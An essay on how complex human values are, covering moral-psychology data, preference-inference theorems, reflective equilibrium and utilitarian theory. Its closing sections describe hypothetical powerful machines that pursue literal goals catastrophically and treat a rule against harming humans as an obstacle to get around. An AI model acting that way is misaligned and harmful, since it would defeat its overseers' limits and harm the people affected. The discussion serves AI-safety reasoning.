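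The results were fairly stable across different kinds of people. Among the 492,921 players who answered questions about their age, education, gender, income, politics and religion, none of these traits changed any of the nine effects by as much as 0.1 or reversed its direction. Countries differed more, and the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents fell into three clusters.

We could write down the nine worldwide effects, to two decimal places, in about 70 bits, roughly the storage for nine typed letters. This doesn't show that moral values are that simple, or even that values about car crashes are, because Awad and colleagues chose the nine factors in advance and the analysis couldn't discover a tenth. One session of thirteen choices between two options also provides at most 13 bits about a person, so even a perfect analysis of it couldn't reveal values that take a million bits to describe.

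Later analyses of these data simplify them further. *Normative uncertainty and societal preferences* counts how often each of the 51,122 respondents who answered all 13 dilemmas followed the principles of several moral theories. It leaves out social status, gender and fitness because, under these theories, they aren't grounds for treating people differently. The resulting profiles are simple partly because the theories are simple, and they can't include concerns that are absent from all the theories.

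Some of the nine numbers may reflect the Moral Machine's forced choices rather than what people want cars to do. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, argue that the game makes people seem to want cars to treat lives unequally, and they report different results from several studies with a revised design. Someone who wants the car to ignore age and wealth can't say so in the game, because she can only choose who dies.

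### Two dimensions of utilitarian thinking

In *Beyond Sacrificial Harm*, Kahane, Everett and colleagues (2017) studied how far ordinary people lean towards utilitarianism. They collected statements from the literature and asked 11 moral philosophers to review them. Online, 960 people then rated their agreement with the resulting 77 statements from 1 to 7. The researchers used factor analysis to look for underlying tendencies, called factors, that explain why answers to different questions are correlated. For example, if people who favour donating a kidney to a stranger also tend to favour giving away spare money, one factor may lie behind both answers.

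The finished questionnaire, the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, has nine statements and two factors:

- **Impartial beneficence** is the willingness to help everyone equally, even at great cost to oneself. One statement says that we should feel obliged to donate a kidney, since we need only one to be healthy.
- **Instrumental harm** is the willingness to hurt some people to help more. One statement says that it is permissible to torture an innocent person if this is necessary to stop a bomb that would kill hundreds.

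A classical utilitarian accepts both instrumental harm and impartial beneficence for the same reason, that only total well-being matters. In ordinary people, the two are only weakly related. The correlation between the scores was 0.04 among the 960 participants and 0.14 in a new sample of 282. Even at 0.14, one score accounts for only about 2% of the variation in the other. *Moral responses to the COVID-19 crisis* found a similar split in dilemmas about the pandemic. One main pattern in people's answers was related to instrumental harm but not to impartial beneficence, and another showed the reverse.

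Among 81 people with expertise in moral philosophy, the correlation was 0.75, so each score accounted for about 56% of the variation in the other. The correlation may be strong because Kahane and colleagues deliberately recruited from groups that lean towards utilitarianism and groups that lean against it. A sample with many people at both extremes will show a strong correlation even if studying philosophy doesn't make people's values more unified. The correlation was also almost the same for graduate students (0.74) and more senior philosophers (0.78).

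The split may not hold everywhere. *People Who Identify with All of Humanity* used a Chinese version of the scale and reports Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely the answers to a set of questions go together. It was 0.79 for impartial beneficence, 0.86 for instrumental harm and 0.89 for all nine statements. If answers to each statement vary by about the same amount, these figures imply a correlation of roughly 0.74 between the two scores. The participants may have had more unified moral views than the American and British philosophers' theories predict for laypeople. The correlation could also arise because agreement always counts as the utilitarian answer, so people who tend to agree with any statement would score high on both.

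A scale with two factors also doesn't show that moral opinion has only two dimensions. The first analysis of the 77 statements found 19 factors by one common criterion and six by another. The 19 factors explained 57% of the variance, a measure of how much people's answers differ. Kahane and colleagues then removed statements that didn't fit any factor and repeated the analysis, ten rounds in all. This left four factors, which explained 43% of the variance. They dropped two of the four, one about honesty and promises and one about traditional morality, partly because these fitted the data less well and partly because they don't distinguish utilitarians from many other people. These are good reasons when designing a short test of utilitarian leanings, but the dropped factors still cover things people value and disagree about.

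The 19 factors aren't a count of human values either. Some of the unexplained 43% must come from careless answers or confusion about the questions, and some could come from opinions about single statements.

### Why a few dimensions don't make values simple

Engineers who train chatbots use reward models, programs that learn from people's choices to predict which answers they will like. One way to allow for differences between people is a low-rank reward model, which gives everyone the same few scoring functions but different weights:

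score for person i = wᵢ₁f₁(x) + wᵢ₂f₂(x) + … + wᵢₖfₖ(x)

Here x is an answer, each f measures some quality of it, and each w is how much the person cares about that quality. Suppose f₁ measures kindness and f₂ measures brevity. Answer A scores 8 for kindness and 2 for brevity, and answer B scores 3 and 9. If Ann's weights are 0.9 and 0.1, she prefers A, by 7.4 to 3.6. If Bob's are 0.2 and 0.8, he prefers B, by 7.8 to 3.2.

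Two weights are enough to describe how Ann differs from Bob, but the program also has to measure kindness. In a real reward model, that may take a neural network with billions of parameters. Similarly, one number can summarise a preference for the young in the Moral Machine because the players already know what a child is. Low-rank models save space by storing these complicated concepts once instead of once per person.

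They can also miss the values people share. If everyone had exactly the same values, a single scoring function would fit them all without personal weights, and there would be no dimensions of disagreement, however complex those values were. Factor analysis can miss shared values for the same reason. If Kahane and colleagues had asked whether it is fine to torture people for fun, nearly everyone would probably have given the lowest rating. The question would then have added almost nothing to the variance, even though opposition to torturing people for fun is surely one of the values people hold most consistently.

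The choices in these studies are also fairly ordinary, and rival theories of well-being often agree about ordinary choices. A model in which people want only happiness could therefore predict most everyday decisions and still leave out something else they value.

Sometimes a small number of dimensions can't even represent ordinary rankings. Thorburn, Polukarov and Ventre, in *Error in the Euclidean Preference Model*, study a model that places people and options in the same space and assumes that everyone prefers the options closest to them. Suppose three people rank three options like this:

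| Person | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Apples | Bread | Cheese |
| Bob | Bread | Cheese | Apples |
| Carol | Cheese | Apples | Bread |

We can't place them on a line, because one of the three foods would lie between the other two. The middle food is never the farthest from anyone, but each food is somebody's worst. Two dimensions are enough, because the foods can form a triangle. Longer cycles of this kind need more dimensions.

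Thorburn and colleagues show that if there are far fewer dimensions than people and options, almost all possible sets of rankings can contain such a cycle and so don't fit the model. They also prove a minimum for the model's average error when it approximates a new random ranking. In some cases, the model puts at least 7% of all pairs of options in the wrong order on average, which is about 13 of the 190 pairs when there are 20 options.

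These results rest on the assumption that every ranking is equally likely, which is clearly false of people, since hardly anyone prefers poison to bread. Real preferences may therefore fit into far fewer dimensions than random ones, so the theorem doesn't show that they are complex. Still, a low-dimensional model can misrepresent preferences that need more dimensions, and a researcher who looks only at the model won't notice.

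Even a perfect fit wouldn't show that the preferences are simple, because a single coordinate can hold a lot of information. Thorburn and colleagues cite a proof by Dominik Peters that some sets of rankings fit the Euclidean model only if we store the positions with exponentially many bits.

### Why behaviour doesn't determine values

All of these methods infer what people value from what they choose or say, so they need an assumption about how well people's choices reflect their values. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), Mindermann and Armstrong prove that we can't derive this assumption from behaviour, and that preferring simple explanations helps less than one might hope.

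Mindermann and Armstrong model a person as a reward function and a planner. The reward function R gives a number to every action in every situation, according to how much she values it. The planner p takes a reward function and produces a policy π, which specifies what she does in every situation. The planner therefore contains all her skill at getting what she wants and all her mistakes. A planner and a reward function are compatible with her behaviour if p(R) = π. Mindermann and Armstrong assume that we already know her entire policy, so we can't learn anything new by watching her for longer.

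With no further assumptions, she could value anything, because for any reward function we pick, there is a planner that ignores it and produces her actual policy. They add, using a result by Everitt and colleagues, that if we choose a policy without knowing her true reward function, we could lose at least half as much, by her standards, as the worst possible choice would lose.

The obvious remedy is Occam's razor: choose the compatible pair with the shortest description, or the lowest Kolmogorov complexity. The theorem shows why this fails:

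1. Anyone who has a compatible pair can work out the policy by running the planner on the reward function. This takes only a short extra program, so no compatible pair can be much shorter than the policy itself.
2. Anyone who has the policy can use a short program to build an absurd pair that is compatible with it. For example, the reward function could be zero everywhere, with a planner that always produces the policy. Or the reward function could give 1 to whatever she does and 0 to everything else, with a planner that picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
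3. These absurd pairs are therefore almost as short as any compatible pair can be, and simplicity doesn't give us a good reason to reject them.
4. We can also take a sensible pair and reverse both parts. The new reward function is −R, and the new planner treats every reward as if it had the opposite sign. The behaviour is the same, and the description is only slightly longer.

Suppose Ann eats cake every afternoon and says each evening that she wishes she hadn't. These explanations all fit:

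| What Ann values | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| Cake, and also complaining about it | Perfectly |
| Her health | Well, except that she can't resist cake |
| Nothing | By a fixed routine that includes cake and complaints |
| Being ill | Badly, since she does the opposite of what would make her ill in everything except cake |

Most people would choose the second explanation. Mindermann and Armstrong think it is probably longer than the absurd ones, but this is a conjecture, not part of the proof. One of their reasons is that a full account of someone's mistakes has to include many details. In a well-known experiment, people changed how much they would pay for various goods after thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A planner would have to specify the strength of the effect for each good. Mindermann and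 Armstrong also point out that people disagree about what is rational. When Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people about a famous pair of gambles, participants gave different answers, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

The conjecture could be wrong. Suppose the shortest program for Ann's behaviour computes it from her real values and her real way of planning. The shortest description of an absurd pair would then have to contain this program, plus a few instructions to turn its output into the absurd pair, so the sensible pair would be shorter. Even then, choosing the shorter pair wouldn't be a very safe way to find her values, because the difference might be only a few dozen bits, and a change of programming language could easily reverse it.

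### How much behaviour counts as value

The theorem is a problem for anyone who infers complex values from complex behaviour. Since the planner and the reward function together produce the policy,

K(π) ≤ K(p) + K(R) + constant.

If behaviour is complex, at least one of the other two must be complex too, but it needn't be the values. Suppose it takes 5 million bits to describe everything a person would do, and use the earlier invented figures of one million bits for pleasure and four million for human values. Ignoring the small constant, there are at least four ways to divide her behaviour:

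| Interpretation | Values | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| She values nothing | A few bits | About 5 million bits |
| She values only pleasure, but often pursues it badly | 1 million bits | At least 4 million bits |
| She values many things | 4 million bits | At least 1 million bits |
| She values doing exactly what she does | About 5 million bits | A few bits |

A hedonist can therefore accept everything psychologists discover about human behaviour and still say that human values are as simple as pleasure. She would treat a mother's preference for her own child as a mistake in the pursuit of total pleasure, and boredom as a rule of thumb for finding new pleasures. Someone who believes in godshatter would count both as values. The two could agree about what every person will do in every situation, so more data about behaviour wouldn't settle which of them is right.

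Mindermann and Armstrong's argument for complexity doesn't settle how complex human values are either. They argue that a sensible pair of planner and reward function is complex, and most of their evidence is about biases, which are part of the planner. A simple reward function with a very complicated planner would fit this evidence just as well.

To make progress, we need what they call normative assumptions, about what people are likely to value or what counts as choosing well. Many economists and computer scientists assume that people choose well apart from random slips. This works badly for Ann, because a mistake she makes every afternoon doesn't look random, so we would conclude that she wants the cake. Mindermann and Armstrong call one attempt promising, which starts from this assumption and then adjusts the planner to fit systematic mistakes.

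Examining the brain might also help. Neuroscientists might find one mechanism that evaluates outcomes and another that plans how to reach them. Finding both would rule out the explanation that Ann values nothing. But if the first mechanism gave cake a high score, we would still have to decide whether the score reflected one of her values or just a craving.

People often agree about who is being irrational, so Mindermann and Armstrong infer that they must already share some normative assumptions. One plausible assumption is that an action is probably a mistake if the person regrets it after thinking clearly about it. By this standard, Ann's cake is a mistake. Most parents don't regret loving their own children more than strangers, so this love would count as one of their values, and the hedonist's interpretation would be wrong about them. That interpretation could still be right about a committed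 utilitarian who does regret loving their own children more.

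## Whether reflection would make human values simpler

If people's values are the ones they would keep after thinking clearly, the complexity of what they want now may not matter much. Dai's 2011 argument against the complexity thesis depends on this idea. He thought people might discard much of what they appear to value, and that we can't tell from the story about evolution which of their drives they would endorse in reflective equilibrium.

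He didn't claim to know that reflection would make anyone's values simple. Treating the values people would endorse on reflection as their real values is partly a decision about how to use the word "values". Someone who uses it for whatever moves people now could accept the rest of the argument and still call human values complex.

Dai's main example was boredom. He agreed that he feels bored and acts on it, but he saw no clear reason to turn this into a preference about the future, and he sometimes wished he got bored less easily. When he asked himself why he might dislike a world where people happily enjoyed the same thing over and over, he found an aversion to things that look too easy. The only explanation he could think of was that he wanted to signal that he likes a challenge, which didn't seem worth basing his real preferences on.

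An unflattering explanation of a desire doesn't show that the desire is a mistake, though. Parents love their children because ancestors who loved theirs left more descendants, and sugar tastes good for much the same reason. If we rejected desires because of origins like these, we would have to reject love and pleasure as well as boredom.

Dai also argued that a person who reflects starts with only intuitions and has to construct her preferences from them, so she needs a reason to include boredom rather than a reason to leave it out. This choice of default could determine the outcome. Suppose someone has 18 desires and can't find a deeper reason for or against any of them. She keeps all 18 if she needs a reason to discard a desire, but under Dai's rule she keeps none, not even her preference for pleasure.

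### Which desires would survive

One commenter replied to Dai that all the detail in a brain is very unlikely to amount to a short rule. The commenter thought simple values deserved no more consideration than the idea that the future should contain a perfect replica of himself from 1995. Dai answered that some of the detail has nothing to do with values, such as exactly how easily someone gets addicted to gambling.

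This is true, but Dai's opponents can accept it, because values would be simple only if nearly all of the detail were irrelevant. Suppose again that it takes 5 million bits to describe everything a person would do. If 99% of this is irrelevant to her values, 50,000 bits remain. To get down to 1,000 bits, she would have to discard 99.98%.

A person is unlikely to simplify her values much by examining her desires one at a time, but she might do it by adopting a principle that replaces them all. A child learning arithmetic makes many odd mistakes, so a full account of how she adds would be long. Once she understands the rules, she endorses those instead, and they fit on a page. Someone with a complicated brain can therefore endorse a short standard, and we can't tell from the amount of detail in the brain whether a similar standard exists for values.

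Another reply is that many desires are self-defending, meaning that a person who has one will use it to decide whether to keep it. A mother would probably refuse a pill that made her love all children equally, because her own child would lose out. Someone who wants varied experiences wouldn't want to become content with a single one.

But beliefs can be self-defending too. A man who believes in a conspiracy may assume that the conspirators planted all the evidence against it, but that is no reason to think he is right. One participant in the exchange therefore suggested that people might reject self-defending desires as false theories about morality, just as they reject false beliefs.

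This comparison works only if desires can be mistaken. Whether the conspiracy exists doesn't depend on how the man reasons. If there are moral facts that don't depend on anyone's attitudes, the mother's preference for her own child could be mistaken in the same way. When a desire biases reflection in its own favor, that is poor evidence that the desire is correct, but fairly good evidence that it will survive reflection. Dai defined values as whatever a person would endorse after reflection, so if the mother would still endorse loving her own child more, that preference is one of her values, even if her love influenced the reflection.

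The result also depends on where someone starts. One commenter said he would begin by strengthening his safeguards against simplifying his values, while Dai would begin by weakening his, so they could end up with very different values. Dai agreed that people could diverge, and thought this could happen through ordinary thinking if they had different intuitions about which intuitions to trust. In *Taking Utilitarianism Seriously*, Woodard (2019) uses reflective equilibrium to defend a version of utilitarianism, but accepts that people who use the method may well reach different conclusions. They disagree about particular cases, abstract principles, and how to trade one off against the other.

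For example, suppose Ann and Bob share the same ten moral judgements and are choosing between two theories. They both give a theory one point for each judgement it fits. Ann then takes off half a point for each principle the theory needs, and Bob takes off a whole point:

| Theory | Judgements it fits | Principles | Ann's score | Bob's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 7 | 1 | 6.5 | 6 |
| Complex | 10 | 5 | 7.5 | 5 |

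Ann ends up with the complex theory and Bob with the simple one. Bob could know everything about evolution and still make this choice, so the evolutionary story doesn't show that he is wrong about his own values. Dai thought that defenders of the complexity thesis might have to settle for the weaker claim that Bob's plans would be bad by their own values. But Ann's case counts against the view that reflection would simplify everyone's values. If people differ in this way, there may be no single answer to how complex human values are.

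### The parity argument

The commenter who described desires as self-defending also thought they were hardly more arbitrary than the stipulations in a fully specified hedonism, such as a rule for counting identical copies of a mind. If a person who removes arbitrary commitments from her values should treat equally arbitrary ones alike, she should probably keep both the desires and the stipulations or remove both. Keeping them would leave human values complex, while removing them would leave hedonism no longer fully specified.

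Some of the hedonist's answers may not be stipulations. If pleasure is a natural kind, scientists could discover what it is, as chemists discovered what water is. Sidgwick's view that animals count follows fairly directly from caring about all pleasure. But it's hard to see what discovery could settle whether a mind running on parts that are 90% reliable has 0.8 or 0.64 of an experience.

A better objection is that the hedonist needs her stipulations in a way that nobody needs a desire for variety. If she drops her rule about copies, she can't rank worlds that contain copies, but someone who drops a desire for variety can still rank worlds by everything else she values. Similarly, a country has to choose which side of the road people drive on, but the arbitrariness of that choice doesn't justify keeping an equally arbitrary law that all cars must be blue. A person could therefore consistently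 decide to keep only the arbitrary commitments she can't do without.

However, the hedonist's rule about copies may amount to a preference for variety. If she counts identical experiences only once, she will prefer a million slightly different dreams to a million identical ones, whereas if she counts each copy separately, she will have no preference. Either way, she takes a position on repetition, and it isn't obvious that her position is less arbitrary than an ordinary person's liking for new experiences.

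The argument also depends on what a person does when she finds that a commitment is arbitrary. Zhao's *Can Moral Anti-Realists Theorize?* examines the philosopher Shelly Kagan's strict rule that we should reject every "dangling" distinction, meaning one whose importance no more general distinction explains. In Kagan's example, a principle based on skin colour fits a slaveholder's intuitions about when he must help someone being whipped, but this fit doesn't justify the principle. By the same rule, a mother would have to give up her special concern for her own child unless something more general explained it.

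Zhao has three objections to using this rule to support simple theories:

- Many dangling distinctions don't seem arbitrary even after reflection, such as the one between friends and strangers.
- People may be surer of a particular judgement than they are of the rule. Most think that drowning someone is worse than letting him drown, and they might well continue to think so after learning that nothing deeper explains it.
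- Explanations have to end somewhere, so every theory has at least one dangling distinction. Kagan's own theory relies on the distinction between doing the most good and doing less.

The point about explanations supports parity. A hedonist who applied the rule strictly would lose her distinction between pleasure and everything else and have no values left. The other objections count against parity, because they suggest that people don't discard commitments just for being arbitrary. People also consider how strongly they hold a commitment. A mother's love for her child is probably much firmer than her opinion about unreliable computers, so the love could survive reflection even if the opinion doesn't.

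The parity argument therefore shows that someone who gives up variety *because* it is arbitrary needs a further reason to keep an equally arbitrary rule about copies, but not that we must accept or reject hedonism and ordinary desires together.

### Indifference and uncertainty

Dai also suggested that a utilitarian who has no intuitions about a question might reasonably conclude that she is indifferent to the answer, rather than uncertain about it. If she is indifferent, she can't get the answer wrong. In the earlier example, someone with a 90% chance of settling each of ten questions correctly had only a 35% chance of getting them all right. If she is indifferent about five of them, she only has to get the other five right, and her chance rises to 59%.

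But someone who is indifferent between two outcomes has often answered the question. Suppose a hedonist has no intuitions about copies and decides she doesn't care whether a world contains one blissful mind or a million identical ones. She has accepted Unification, the view that identical experiences count only once. To remain neutral, she would have to be indifferent between two *rules*, Unification and counting every copy, and happy to let a coin toss decide whether the million minds are worth a million times as much as one or no more than one.

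A small improvement to one option can also test whether someone is indifferent between two. Suppose she can't decide between 100 people with a well-being of 10 each and 1,000 people with a well-being of 2 each, because the average view favours the smaller population and the total view favours the larger one. If she is indifferent, raising the smaller population's well-being from 10 to 11 should make her choose it. If she still can't decide, she wasn't indifferent. She may be uncertain which population is better, or her values may not rank them.

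Most people would probably not be indifferent to large questions, such as whether total or average well-being matters. Indifference is more plausible for small ones, such as whether an unreliable computer has 0.80 or 0.79 of an experience. Such indifference could simplify other values too. Someone who values both freedom and friendship may not care about the third decimal place of the weight she gives each, so a description of her values could leave it out.

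### Simplicity as evidence for a moral theory

A person might also choose simple values because she thinks a simple moral theory is more likely to be true. Some utilitarians compare ethics to physics. Physicists would prefer a theory with one fundamental force to a theory with 26 if it explained everything the other did, and these utilitarians argue that we should similarly prefer a single moral principle to a long list of duties or virtues.

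Ross (1930), in *What Makes Right Acts Right?*, a chapter of *The Right and the Good*, denies that a single principle explains what makes acts right. Suppose someone can do equal good by keeping a promise or by helping a person to whom she has promised nothing. If only the amount of good matters, it makes no difference which she does, but Ross has no doubt that she should keep the promise. He thinks it "more important that our theory fit the facts than that it be simple".

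Ross proposed a list of "prima facie duties", considerations that count for or against an act but can be outweighed by others. They include keeping promises, making up for past wrongs, returning favours, helping others and not harming them. He insisted that these duties were not arbitrary, because each depends on a circumstance that clearly matters, such as having made a promise.

Ross thought that reflection could change people's moral views. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010), he treated moral convictions as the data of ethics, but thought that some could turn out to be illusions, as some sense perceptions do. He would reject a conviction if it conflicted with others that stood up better to reflection, but not just to make a theory neater. He suggested that some of our strongest repulsions might be relics of forgotten totems and fetishes,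 which resembles Dai's explanation of his own boredom.

His method also makes morality somewhat simpler. For example, he derived the duty not to lie from the duties not to harm people and to keep promises, since he thought anyone who enters a conversation implicitly promises to speak honestly. The encyclopedia lists five basic duties in his theory. But the number of duties is a poor guide to the theory's length, because Ross thought no principle determines which duty takes priority when they conflict. He compared weighing them to judging the beauty of a poem as a whole. A program that reproduced these judgements might need far more text to weigh the duties than to list them.

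Zhao's paper offers a way to decide how much fit to give up for simplicity. Suppose there are ten kinds of act, such as injuring people and breaking promises, and we judge all ten to be wrong. If each falls under a separate duty, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combinations of right and wrong. If these are equally likely, the one we observe has a probability of 1/1,024. A single principle based on one of ten possible features allows only ten combinations, so if one of them matches our judgements, its probability is 1/10. Our judgements would then favour a single principle over separate duties by about 102 to 1.

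If the best single principle conflicts with one of the ten judgements, the result depends on how reliable our judgements are. These odds assume that mistakes are independent, that the other nine features fit too badly to matter, and that both hypotheses were equally plausible at the start:

| Chance that a judgement is mistaken | What the ten judgements favour |
|---|---|
| 10% | A single principle, by about 4 to 1 |
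| 1% | Neither, since the odds are about even |
| 0.1% | Separate duties, by about 10 to 1 |

Ross compared our knowledge of basic duties to our knowledge of mathematical axioms, so he belongs near the bottom of the table. Zhao contrasts him with Michael Huemer, who is more willing to revise our intuitions because he thinks bias and other unreliable processes could have produced many of them.

The calculation probably overstates the case for the single principle. A pluralist needn't think all 1,024 combinations are equally likely, since she might have expected from the start that injuring people would be wrong. If she had an independent 80% chance of predicting each judgement correctly, her chance of predicting all ten would be about 11%, slightly higher than the single principle's 10%.

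### Facts and values

This argument also assumes that there are moral facts. A commenter in the 2011 exchange objected that the usual arguments for Occam's razor apply to facts but not to values. Zhao similarly concludes that without moral facts, there may be no good reason to revise our moral judgements heavily for the sake of simplicity. A hedonistic utilitarian may have to do a lot of calculation to answer a question that most people answer at once, which counts against the suggestion that simple theories are more convenient.

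Zhao also thinks that a personal taste for simplicity can't justify moral demands on other people. He compares such demands to insisting that a group watch a film together when everyone else wants to go to the park. But Dai was asking about a person's *own* values, and taste is more relevant there. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett wrote that he wanted fairly general principles to guide him, because he wished to be "whole and interconnected". If someone still has this wish after reflection, her values may be simple partly because she wants them to be, which gives her no evidence that anyone else's values are simple.

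Even if there are facts to discover, philosophers disagree about whether the razor works outside science. Huemer (2009), in *When Is Parsimony a Virtue?*, considers four explanations of why simplicity is a virtue in scientific theories and finds that none extends naturally to debates about whether everything is physical and whether abstract objects exist. Bradley (2018), in *Philosophers Should Prefer Simpler Theories*, replies that the arguments for simplicity in science do apply in philosophy. Roche (2018), in *The Perils of Parsimony*, rejects the more general claim that a more parsimonious theory is more probable, other things being equal.

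It also matters which kind of simplicity a hedonist claims. *Parsimony in Theories of Welfare* (2021), a post on a philosophy blog, argues that hedonism doesn't require fewer kinds of things to exist than pluralism does, because both accept that pleasure, knowledge and friendship exist and that some things are good for people. Hedonists and pluralists disagree only about which things are good for people.

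A commenter on the post thought the real worry was about unexplained facts. A pluralist may have to accept, without further explanation, that pleasure, knowledge and friendship are each good for us and that other things aren't. Someone who thinks they are good because we want them has one explanation for all three. But another commenter pointed out that this theory will probably have to appeal to what people would want under ideal conditions and then explain why those conditions matter rather than others, so it may just leave different facts unexplained.

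### Woodard's more complex utilitarianism

Utilitarians don't have to claim that their theory is simple. Woodard develops a complex version and tries to show that it can match the complexity of our ethical ideas. He keeps the claims that good outcomes explain the rest of ethics, that only well-being is good in itself, and that the value of an outcome is the sum of the goods and bads in it. But he distinguishes act-based reasons, which are reasons to make outcomes better, from pattern-based reasons, which are reasons to play one's part in a good pattern of action. A pattern-based reason could explain why someone should keep off a new lawn even if her footsteps would do no harm. Woodard also uses such reasons to explain moral rights.

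With this addition, Woodard also has to specify which patterns give people reasons. In earlier work, he rejected the requirement that others be willing to play their parts, but he now accepts a form of it. His theory also requires people to judge the relative importance of competing considerations, so ethics is "much messier than a series of calculations". He defends utilitarianism by arguing that its basic claims are plausible and that a developed version fits our judgements. This defence could succeed however long the finished theory is.

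### If the finished theory is long

If defining pleasure takes a million bits, a hedonist can't use the shortness of "maximise pleasure" as evidence that her theory is simple. But her theory could still be simpler than pluralist rivals, which also need a definition of pleasure.

One way to make Occam's razor precise is to halve a theory's initial probability for every extra bit in its description. A theory's advantage over another then depends on the difference in length between their descriptions. In the earlier invented example, describing hedonism takes one million bits and describing human values takes four million, so the initial odds favour hedonism by 2³⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ to 1, even though its description is very long.

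This razor is far too strong for a hedonist to rely on. Suppose each of our moral judgements has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being mistaken. Each judgement that fits the longer theory but conflicts with hedonism then reduces hedonism's advantage by about ten bits, so hedonism could conflict with 300,000 such independent judgements and still be more probable. But the theory that all outcomes are equally good takes only a few bits, so it starts with an advantage of nearly a million bits over hedonism, which would take about 100,000 judgements to overcome. A hedonist who is sure that pain is bad relies on far fewer judgements, so she has already given them more weight than they would have under this razor. She can't then apply it at full strength to judgements about friendship and knowledge.

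A weaker razor may still favour theories that explain many judgements with one principle, as in Zhao's argument. They keep this advantage even if the principle needs a long definition. But two definitions of pleasure that agree about injuries, promises and favours explain our judgements about those things equally well, even if they disagree about reward registers or copied minds. Ordinary moral judgements could therefore give someone a good reason to be a hedonist, but almost no reason to prefer one complete version of hedonism to another.

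## Writing values down or learning them from people

A machine that maximises pleasure needs one complete version of hedonism, so somebody has to choose between versions that ordinary moral judgements barely distinguish. One participant in the 2011 exchange suggested that a future utilitarian should work out her exact theory. She wouldn't have to convince other utilitarians, the participant added, because she only needs the theory she would endorse after reflection. A critic who thought utilitarians had made too little progress for this replied that their theories left huge gaps, which people filled with intuitions about individual cases, and warned that "even a little uncertainty about many dimensions means probably going wrong".

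The rival plan was coherent extrapolated volition, in which programmers write down a procedure for finding out what people would want. The critic thought that even a utilitarian who didn't care about everyone else's wishes should want a machine to extrapolate her own. She then has to choose whether to rely on what she thinks now or on a machine's prediction of what she would think later.

### The chance of getting every choice right

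If she has an independent 90% chance of settling each choice correctly, as in the earlier example with ten choices, her chance of getting all of them right is about 31% for 11 choices and about 12% for 20. To have a 90% chance overall, she would need to be about 99% reliable on each of 11 choices, or 99.5% on each of 20, and few people could claim such reliability on questions about population size or copied minds.

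Her odds could be worse even if her reliability still averages 90%. If she is 99% reliable on nine choices but 50% reliable on the other two, perhaps the definition of pleasure and the rule for infinite worlds, her chance of getting all 11 right is about 23%.

Her odds could also be much better, because the choices may not be independent. If she is 90% reliable on each of 11 choices, her chance of getting them all right could be anywhere from 0 to 90%. It is 90% if she always gets either all of them right or all of them wrong. It could be zero if her mistakes rarely coincide, because 11 risks of 10% add up to 110%, which is enough for every case to include at least one mistake.

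Something in between seems more likely. Suppose there is an 80% chance that her general approach to ethics is sound. If it is, she gets each choice right 98% of the time. Otherwise, she gets each one right only 58% of the time. She is still 90% reliable on each choice, but her chance of getting all 11 right rises to 64%, and her chance of getting all 20 right rises to 53%. But when she gets any of the 11 wrong, she makes about three mistakes on average, compared with 1.6 if the choices are independent.

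The harm also depends on what a mistake costs. This table shows how much of the possible value she can expect if the choices are independent and each mistake multiplies the remaining value by the same factor:

| Effect of each mistake | 11 choices | 20 choices |
|---|---|---|
| Destroys everything | 31% | 12% |
| Halves what is left | 57% | 36% |
| Removes 5% of what is left | 95% | 90% |

If only three of the 11 choices matter much, she has a 73% chance of getting those three right. The critic is therefore right about the chance of making *some* mistake, unless the choices are strongly correlated, but this doesn't show that the result would be bad.

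A narrow target isn't necessarily hard to hit. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) points out that very few ways of shaping metal produce a machine that flies, yet aircraft are common because engineers aimed at flight. But those engineers could build another prototype after a crash, while a person who gives an unstoppable machine a permanent goal gets only one attempt.

### Being ready to commit

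The reader who commented on Yudkowsky's Arbital entry thought that we aren't ready for such a commitment, and wouldn't be even if all humans wanted only diamonds. The reader wasn't convinced that the complexity of our values matters to policy as long as we aren't ready.

The diamond example is plausible because even people who wanted only diamonds would have to decide how much risk to take to get more of them, and how to compare infinite amounts. They would also need to be sure that the machine's definition of a diamond had no loopholes. People who wouldn't commit to a goal that simple would have another reason to wait if they found that their values were ten times more complex.

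A reply beneath the comment argues that the degree of complexity does matter for more limited machines. If we were unsure only about humanity's best long-term future, and had a simple, reliable way to tell good outcomes from catastrophes in ordinary jobs, we could build a machine to do those jobs and leave the larger question for later. But we may not know how to get a machine to paint all the cars pink without filling galaxies with pink cars, or how to make it pause safely when someone presses a button, in which case even the limited machine is dangerous.

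We should worry more about the complexity of a rule for avoiding catastrophes than about the complexity of everything we value. A complete description of the best future could take millions of bits, while the rule could take a few thousand. People who had the rule could be wrong about the rest for a long time without bringing about a catastrophe.

### Simple moral theories as goals

Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, tested simple theories by imagining a genie that will return in fifty years and permanently enforce whatever consistent moral principles we give it. They call it a Golem Genie, after the creature in Jewish folklore that does exactly what its master says. It has enormous power and takes every instruction literally. They expect a sufficiently powerful machine to be similar, and suggest what it might do with some well-known goals:

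| Goal | What the machine might do |
|---|---|
| Maximise human pleasure | Alter our brains so that lying still feels as good as possible |
| Minimise human suffering | Kill everyone painlessly |
| Satisfy as many human desires as possible | Make everyone want only to lie on the ground |

For the first goal, they use a definition from neuroscience, in which pleasure is a "gloss" that certain small regions of the brain add to sensations, rather than a sensation itself. The machine could therefore choose whichever sensation is easiest to produce and add as much gloss to it as possible. For the third goal, they point out that desires conflict, both between people and within one person. Two people can't both win the same race, so it may be easier to remove the desire to win than to satisfy it.

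In their view, rules work no better. If programmers keep a rule against harming humans separate from the machine's goal, the machine will treat the rule as an obstacle and look for a way around it. If they make the rule part of the goal, they have to define "harm", and defining it as pain in the brain leads to the same problems as defining pleasure.

These examples are good evidence that a short goal can fail badly, at least by the standards of people who dislike the resulting worlds. Muehlhauser and Helm infer from our dislike of the first kind of world that we value more than pleasure, but a committed hedonist could welcome that world. They accept that they can't show every existing theory would go wrong, and they leave readers to test others, such as Ross's duties and theories that give priority to the worse off.

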